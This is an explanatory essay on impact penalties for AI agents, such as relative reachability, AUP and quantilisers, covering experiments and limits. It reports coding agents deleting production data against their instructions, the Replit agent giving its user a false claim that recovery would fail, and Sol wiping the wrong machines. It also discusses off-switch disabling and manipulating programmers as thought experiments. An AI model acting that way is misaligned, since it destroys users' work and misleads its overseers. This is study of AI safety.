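Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured irreversibility directly. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

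> R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route

The discount factor γ (gamma) is 1 or slightly less. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss over all states *s*:

> penalty = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0)

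A room with a vase that is intact or broken and a door that is open or closed has four possible states. The agent can open or close the door, break the vase or do nothing. If γ is 0.99, the penalty for opening the door is about 0.005, because the agent needs one step to close it again. The penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.5, a hundred times as large, because the agent can never get back to the two states with an intact vase.

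A simpler penalty would check only whether the agent can still return to the baseline. But the agent would receive the maximum penalty for breaking one vase and no further penalty for breaking another 99. Relative reachability improves on this by penalizing every broken vase, but each one adds less than the last. With γ at 1, the penalty for breaking *n* vases is 1 − ½ⁿ. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and all the vases after the tenth together less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which might help but would again require information about human values.

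Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on that goal in future if it took action *a* now. The penalty for the action is

> sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)| ÷ sum of Qᵢ(do nothing)

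The extra goals can be random because a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have written down. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that introduced the method, says that painting cars pink has little impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has a large impact because hardly anything else would then be possible.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent that expected people to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. Penalizing gains also discourages the agent from acquiring power. But Naiff and Goel point out that the penalty covers only what the agent itself can do, so the agent could build a second machine that acquires the power instead.

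Relative reachability and AUP do not depend on irreversible changes clustering at particular values. If a lake becomes permanently turbid at an ordinary phosphorus level, the agent is penalized for the lost options just as it would be at a record level. The penalty for pushing a variable to an extreme is small if the agent can easily reverse all the effects. However, both methods require the agent to predict the loss. Keeping phosphorus at an ordinary level might protect the lake even if the agent could not predict tipping points, but a penalty on lost options would not.

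These penalties also treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a limit on how much a reversible change can matter. Suppose an agent can get from one state to another, and back again, in at most *k* steps each way. If a goal pays between 0 and 1 per step, the most the agent can earn on it differs between the two states by at most

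> (1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.97, the limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, about 9 for ten steps and about 32 for a hundred, compared with about 33 for a permanent change. Choosing γ is therefore much like choosing the time limit in a definition of "irreversible".

### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a small board. In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent tries to reach another square.

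If the baseline is the starting state, an eaten dish counts as an irreversible change, whoever ate it. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues use the term interference for cases like this, where the agent prevents changes that would have happened without it.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a different problem in the second game, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps being penalized for it. The agent's best plan is to collect the reward and then undo its own useful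 work by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase from the belt, and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, the agent has to compare two forecasts, one with its latest action and one without, and assume in both that it does nothing afterwards. Otherwise, putting a vase on the belt would look harmless, because the vase is still intact at that point.

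This baseline also has problems. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will soon crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car would receive no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, worry that such an agent might even rate letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action.

Some offsetting is also useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that would lead the agent to close the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a short period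 and compares the whole plan with doing nothing. It would then have a reason to close the door, but not to reverse something it did years ago that people now depend on.

### The early experiments

A badly chosen impact penalty can make an agent behave worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the intended behaviour. In the sushi game, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the inaction and stepwise baselines. In the vase game, the agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while an agent with a relative reachability penalty (γ = 0.99) scored 0 with the inaction baseline but did well with the stepwise baseline.

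The penalties were more clearly useful in a third game, where an agent taking the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and can't retrieve it. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with either penalty.

Turner and colleagues ran variants of AUP through five gridworlds, using 30 random extra goals.

| Agent | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Rescues vase and doesn't put it back | Doesn't block a pallet meant for someone else |
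|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The table supports the choice of baseline more strongly than the choice to measure goals rather than states, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The penalised agents in the table had perfect models of their tiny worlds, and a version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

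SafeLife is a much larger test, with billions of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley built it on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for leaving the fragile green patterns alone, so damage to them measures side effects.

Wainwright and Eckersley first tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. This partly worked in levels where nothing moved by itself. On pattern-building tasks, a moderate penalty reduced damage to the green patterns from 0.35 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 48% to 42%.

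In levels with "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells, the same kind of penalty made the agent interfere on a large scale. On pattern-removal tasks, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying cells that hadn't been there at the start. Random variation alone gives a score of about 0.1. Damage to the green patterns fell only from 0.28 to 0.23.

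Turner and colleagues then tried AUP in SafeLife, with one extra goal that a neural network generated from random exploration. They compared it with an agent with no penalty and one penalized for every changed cell.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Agent that paid for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
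| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP's advantage was clearest in the levels with spawners, where the world changed by itself. In the other levels, the agent caused nearly every change, so penalizing all changes was a reasonable way to protect the green patterns. Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain some of their results. Four or eight extra goals worked worse than one, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. When they made the penalty large enough, the agent stopped moving.

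### Penalties for language models

The agents in those experiments could do nothing outside their games. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language models, which can judge actions described in words. One of their tests used text adventure games in which people had labelled unethical choices. A stronger model rated how useful each available action was. Five weaker models rated the same actions on matters such as honesty, fairness and preventing harm. The penalty was

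> sum of |rating of the action − rating of the baseline action| over the five models

These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. Overman and Bayati raised λ after each avoidable violation and lowered it slightly after each step without one, to bring the violation rate toward a chosen target.

| Setting, in one of the games | Violation rate | Average reward |
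|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The looser target cut violations by about two-fifths with no apparent loss of reward, but the strictest one reduced reward by about a quarter. This is decent evidence that the formula can be useful beyond gridworlds. But the five models rated ethics, not lost options, so the test provides little evidence about irreversible change. Overman and Bayati note that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It raises λ only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first failure is permanent.

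### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

An agent can also stay near the status quo by acting much as people already do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed quantilisers for this in 2015. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, an agent told to cure cancer would then be unlikely to do it by giving patients another fatal disease, because people rarely try that.

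The method comes with a guarantee. Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before, and no action more likely than that. Therefore

> expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

Suppose ordinary behaviour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and *q* is 1%. The quantiliser's risk is then at most 1%, which it reaches only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If disastrous actions are just as common in the top 1% as elsewhere, the risk stays at 1 in 10,000.

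The guarantee doesn't require anyone to specify the disaster, but it depends on how safe ordinary behaviour is. If ordinary behaviour has a 1% risk of disaster, the limit on the risk is 100%, which is no protection. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Over 100 independent decisions, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision adds up to about 1%, while a risk of 1% per decision adds up to 63%. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how the costs of different steps combine, and shows that finding the best policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

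*When to use quantilization* explains why somebody might choose a quantiliser over an impact penalty. An agent that maximises reward minus a penalty tends to settle on one action. If that action has a flaw that neither the reward nor the penalty captures, there is no limit on the harm. A quantiliser spreads its choices over many actions, so it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. But its guarantee assumes that ordinary actions don't do enormous good that the designers failed to count. If they do, a quantiliser might stop taking them, and only plain imitation is safe.

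Developers of language models often use a related penalty. When they train a model to earn rewards, they subtract points for drifting away from the model they started with. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

> KL = average of ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model), over the new model's outputs

When *q* is 1%, a quantiliser is 100 times as likely as ordinary behaviour to produce each action it might choose, so its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is ln 100, or about 4.6. KL divergence limits the average increase in probability but not the largest, so another model with the same divergence could raise the probability of a disastrous output from 1 in 10,000 to about 57%. The quantiliser could raise it to at most 1%. Even a divergence of 0.1 would allow a risk of about 2%.

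## Which irreversible changes would such a penalty prevent?

Lakes, welds, banks and power grids fail in more varied ways than the vases and boxes in gridworlds, and a penalty that prevents one kind of failure may have no effect on another.

A distance penalty grows as the world moves further from the baseline, while an option penalty, such as relative reachability or AUP, grows as the agent closes off more options. Here, a change counts as irreversible if people can't restore within a month what they lost without remaking it from scratch. An extreme value is still one in the outermost 5% of a variable's past values.

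An option penalty works only if the agent can predict the loss. A distance penalty may discourage a harmful plan even when the agent can't foresee the harm, if the plan moves some driver a long way. The second column of the table therefore describes an agent that can't foresee the change, and the third describes one that has the knowledge in the last column.

| How the change begins | Would a distance penalty catch it without foresight? | Would an option penalty catch it with foresight? | What the agent must know for the option penalty to work |
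|---|---|---|---|
| A push past a known limit | Yes, if the limit is far from ordinary values | Yes | Where the limit is |
| Slow damage at ordinary loads | No | Mostly too late | How much damage there is and what each load adds |
| A chance jump from moderate conditions | No | Only in proportion to the added risk | How much the plan raises the probability |
| Change that is too fast | Only if faster change costs more | Yes | How fast the system can adapt |
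| A small last trigger | No | Yes, unless something else would soon have set it off | How close the system already is to failing |
| A course already heading for disaster | No, and it may discourage a rescue | No, and AUP may discourage a rescue | What will happen if nobody acts |
| Quiet destruction, such as deleting the only copy of a file | No | Yes | Whether another copy exists |

### Limits, wear and speed

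A distance penalty works best against actions that push a variable far beyond its recorded range. It discourages an agent from doubling the load on a bridge even if the agent has no information about yield stress. But if people know the limit, they can forbid the agent to cross it, which adds no penalty while the agent stays well below. The distance penalty is more useful for limits that nobody has located, such as the warming at which the Amazon would die back. It also has to measure the right variable. The cod catches of the 1980s were ordinary in tonnes and extreme only as a share of the remaining fish.

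A distance penalty doesn't prevent fatigue, because each load is of ordinary size. An option penalty could include the damage, but the discount factor γ makes most of it count for almost nothing. Suppose a weld can take *N* more loads, and one of AUP's extra goals gives 1 point for each step that uses the weld. When the agent loads the weld for its own task, that goal loses its last point, which is *N* steps away and so is worth only γᴺ now. With γ at 0.97, that is less than a trillionth of a point when 1,000 loads remain and about 0.05 when 100 remain. The agent incurs 95% of the total penalty over the last hundred loads, when the weld is nearly worn out.

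When jumps happen by chance, the agent is penalized only for the risk it adds. If its plan raises the chance of losing a lake from 0.1% to 0.5%, the option penalty is 1/250 of the penalty for certain loss, which will rarely stop the agent. Taking such a risk once may be the right decision, but an agent that takes a hundred of them, each with a different lake, has about a one-in-three chance of causing at least one loss.

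Whether a distance penalty discourages speed depends on its formula. Suppose the agent moves a driver by 9 units in equal steps, and the penalty for each step is the distance moved. The total penalty is 9 whether the agent takes 8 steps or 90. If the penalty is the square of the distance instead, the total is about 10 for 8 steps and 0.9 for 90. The squared version would discourage rate-induced tipping even if nobody knew the critical speed, provided the designers had chosen the right driver.

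### Last triggers and dangerous inaction

The transformer trip that began the final collapse of the Iberian grid removed about 1% of Spain's generation, so a penalty based on the size of that step would have been tiny. An option penalty would penalize an agent for the whole collapse if it caused the trip and foresaw the result. But if another disturbance was about to cause the same collapse, the penalty would be almost zero, because the collapse would also happen without the agent's action.

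The article *low impact*, from the AI alignment site Arbital, describes a version of this problem with two AI systems that share a task. If either stops, the other takes over. Each can therefore calculate that it makes hardly any difference, even though together they change a great deal.

A penalty measured against the usual baselines can discourage an agent from preventing a disaster that is already coming. Suppose a dam will fail tomorrow and an agent could save the town below by opening a spillway. With an inaction baseline, saving the town is as large a deviation as destroying a safe one, just as the rescued vase counted as a deviation on the conveyor belt. A penalty that counts only lost options wouldn't discourage the rescue, but the agent's reason to attempt it would have to come from the task.

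Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy to replace inaction as the baseline, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They also point out a problem with forecasts that assume the agent does nothing after its next action. An agent can't plan a jump properly if the forecast leaves out the landing. Such a forecast would also show a surgeon's first cut as a wound left open.

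### Deleting a database

AI agents have already destroyed data with ordinary commands. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's hosting provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

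In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer and sent a deletion request. Railway's system accepted the request as it would have from any automated script. A person deleting the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent's request had no such delay.

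A penalty on air pressure or share prices would have been almost zero for this request. A penalty on the amount of data changed would have been large, but no larger than for deleting a spare copy of the same size, which programmers do all the time. An option penalty could differ between the two deletions if the agent knew which copy was which. Abdelwahab writes that agents often don't distinguish a company's live system from its test system.

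Railway later recovered all the data, so the deletion wasn't irreversible. Fortune (2025) describes an earlier deletion that was also reversible. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the old version wouldn't work. Lemkin restored the data anyway. An option penalty depends on the agent's estimate of what people can undo, and this agent's statement about that was wrong.

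An AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season weeks before its release, and the edit could not be restored because the backup had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Editors have to cut the whole season again from the raw footage, which survived. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

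Developers have mostly responded by training against this kind of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. OpenAI trained that model alongside a simulated user who kept editing the same files, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports difficult tests in which models had to undo their own work without touching the user's. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work 57% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On a separate test of avoiding overwrites, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, below GPT-5.5's 0.88. By September 2026, OpenAI had found the newer GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions such as losing data.

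Two of Sol's mistakes would be hard for any general penalty to prevent. The Decoder reports that in a handful of cases, GPT-5.6 mishandled a setting for temporary files and wiped the user's entire home directory. An agent can't count the options lost by running a command if it doesn't know the command will delete anything important. In the other case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it ran its clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. Deleting any three machines changes the world by about the same amount, whether or not the user still wants them.

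Much of this problem can be avoided for files. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user approves them and keeps snapshots that the agent can return to. The agent corrected its own mistakes in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still review every change. On 112 routine tasks, it succeeded as often as with the ordinary set-up and interrupted the user less. Railway made a similar change after the PocketOS deletion, adding the 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. This approach doesn't require measuring impact, but it does require something to restore from, such as a snapshot, which doesn't exist for a lake.

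### A bucket of water

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argues that any measure of irreversibility must depend on human preferences. In Armstrong's example, a robot's quickest way across a shallow pool is to run through it, kicking a bucket of water into the pool on the way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can undo the change in seconds by refilling the bucket. If they need that exact balance for an industrial process, restoring it is hard. If the water is the last bath water of somebody's dead husband, nobody can restore it.

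The robot makes the same physical change each time. Armstrong adds that it can't play it safe by always avoiding the bucket, because nearly every action is irreversible in some way that someone could conceivably care about, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, replied that designers can set a low λ when the task matters more than the bucket, such as when the robot is on its way to put out a fire. They can also give more weight to the states or goals that people value, and the agent could infer some of those weights from how people have already arranged the world. Krakovna thought an impact penalty could depend on human values, as long as it needed less information about them than learning everything people want would. Armstrong agreed, noting that people with very different values can still agree on what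 counts as low impact.

Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, thought the example missed the point. He sees the penalty as a way to stop an agent from taking power away from people, and literal reversibility hardly matters for that. This is a fair defence of AUP as a safeguard against takeover, but it does less to address the widow's case.

Another commenter, Michael Cohen, suggested that AUP might handle the industrial case without knowing anyone's preferences. For most goals, spilling the water is only a setback because a new batch has to be made, so the penalty would be higher for an expensive mixture than for a cheap one. That seems plausible for anything with a practical use. But very few randomly chosen goals would depend on one man's bath water, so the average penalty for spilling it would be close to the penalty for spilling ordinary water.

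Donald Hobson added a case in which the bucket will later go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are slightly wrong. Hobson proposed testing whether the robot's action would knowably affect a large amount of energy. This test would let a robot disturb the weather by walking about, since it can't tell whether it is causing a hurricane or preventing one, but not twitch its elbow in a way it knew would cause one. The test might work for last triggers that an agent can foresee, but it would miss the deletion of a database, which involves hardly any energy.

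### Drastic ways to have little impact

A capable agent might also keep its measured impact low in ways nobody intended. The paper *low impact* lists several, all of them thought experiments. An AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or build a weather-control system so that its later actions don't disturb the weather. It might also nudge its programmers towards giving it tasks with smaller side effects. The SafeLife agents that kept destroying new yellow cells showed a mild form of the same incentive.

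Other difficulties on the list make the penalty useless. Every movement has a tiny effect on every atom within reach, so if the penalty counts the variables affected, every action gets the maximum penalty and the agent behaves as if there were none. Designers might not notice this in training, because a simple AI's model of the world contains only a few effects of each action. The problem would appear once the model improved, when people might no longer be able to shut the AI down. Chaos could have a similar result. If any movement will rearrange the atmosphere anyway, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid choosing an arrangement that suits it.

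A badly written formula can also make the penalty too strong. If the formula is a fraction whose denominator comes close to zero in some very unlikely future, the agent will put all its effort into making that future even less likely.

Designers could try to exempt the consequences of completing the task from the penalty, but this could also exempt harmful ones. If people ask for pink cars, the agent shouldn't have to stop them from noticing the colour. However, if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, their spread is also a consequence of the task. The obvious difference is that people would object to the machines and not to the colour, but the penalty was supposed to avoid relying on such judgements.

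### The cost of false alarms

Vaccination campaigns and new infrastructure also move the world far from the status quo, often permanently. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century before health workers eradicated it. The number of infections is now zero, which would have been an extreme value in any earlier century, and people hope it stays there. A distance penalty would have counted heavily against the eradication campaign. If the two laboratories that still hold the virus destroyed their samples, relative reachability with equal weights would penalize the loss of the virus as it would the loss of a vase.

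A penalty can also steer an agent towards the wrong kind of change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the preference for toxic waste in place. The same kind of penalty would discourage a controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so for free.

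The harm done by a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. In a hypothetical example, people consider 1,000 plans, 10 of which would cause an irreversible disaster. A filter flags any plan that would push an important variable to an extreme. It flags 6 of the 10 dangerous plans and 100 of the 990 harmless ones, so about 6% of the flagged plans are dangerous. If people reject every flagged plan, they lose about 17 harmless plans for each disaster they prevent. If they only review the flagged plans more closely, they have to do 106 reviews.

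But reviews take time, and delay can also do permanent harm. If an epidemic kills 1,000 people a week and a vaccine would stop it, a two-week delay for review leads to 2,000 more deaths.

### A first filter, or false assurance?

Someone who knew nothing about tipping points could build such a filter from just past records and a cut-off. Past data suggest that even a crude filter can catch many disasters. For example, red zones that covered 23% of years preceded 64% of financial crises. The filter might catch a larger share of the disasters an optimiser would cause than of past ones, if optimisers do push neglected variables to extremes.

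Using distance to decide what people should check also avoids some of the trouble with λ, because nobody has to work out how much task reward a given change is worth. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. *low impact* similarly proposes that the AI list a plan's largest effects for its operators to approve. With a good measure, the operators would see every large effect, even if the measure couldn't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

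But people may then trust the plans that the filter has cleared. In the example, 4 of the 894 cleared plans are dangerous, which is less than half the original rate. Suppose that before they had the filter, people reviewed every plan and caught 7 of the 10 dangerous ones. If they now review only the flagged plans and catch the same share of dangerous ones, they catch about 4 of the 6 and miss the 4 that the filter cleared. Nearly 6 dangerous plans get through instead of 3, even though the filter works as designed.

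The agent's choices could make this worse. If it picked a cleared plan at random, the chance of disaster would be about 0.4%. But an optimising agent picks the plan with the highest score, which may be one that does something drastic in a way the filter doesn't measure. If so, it will choose one of the four dangerous plans every time.
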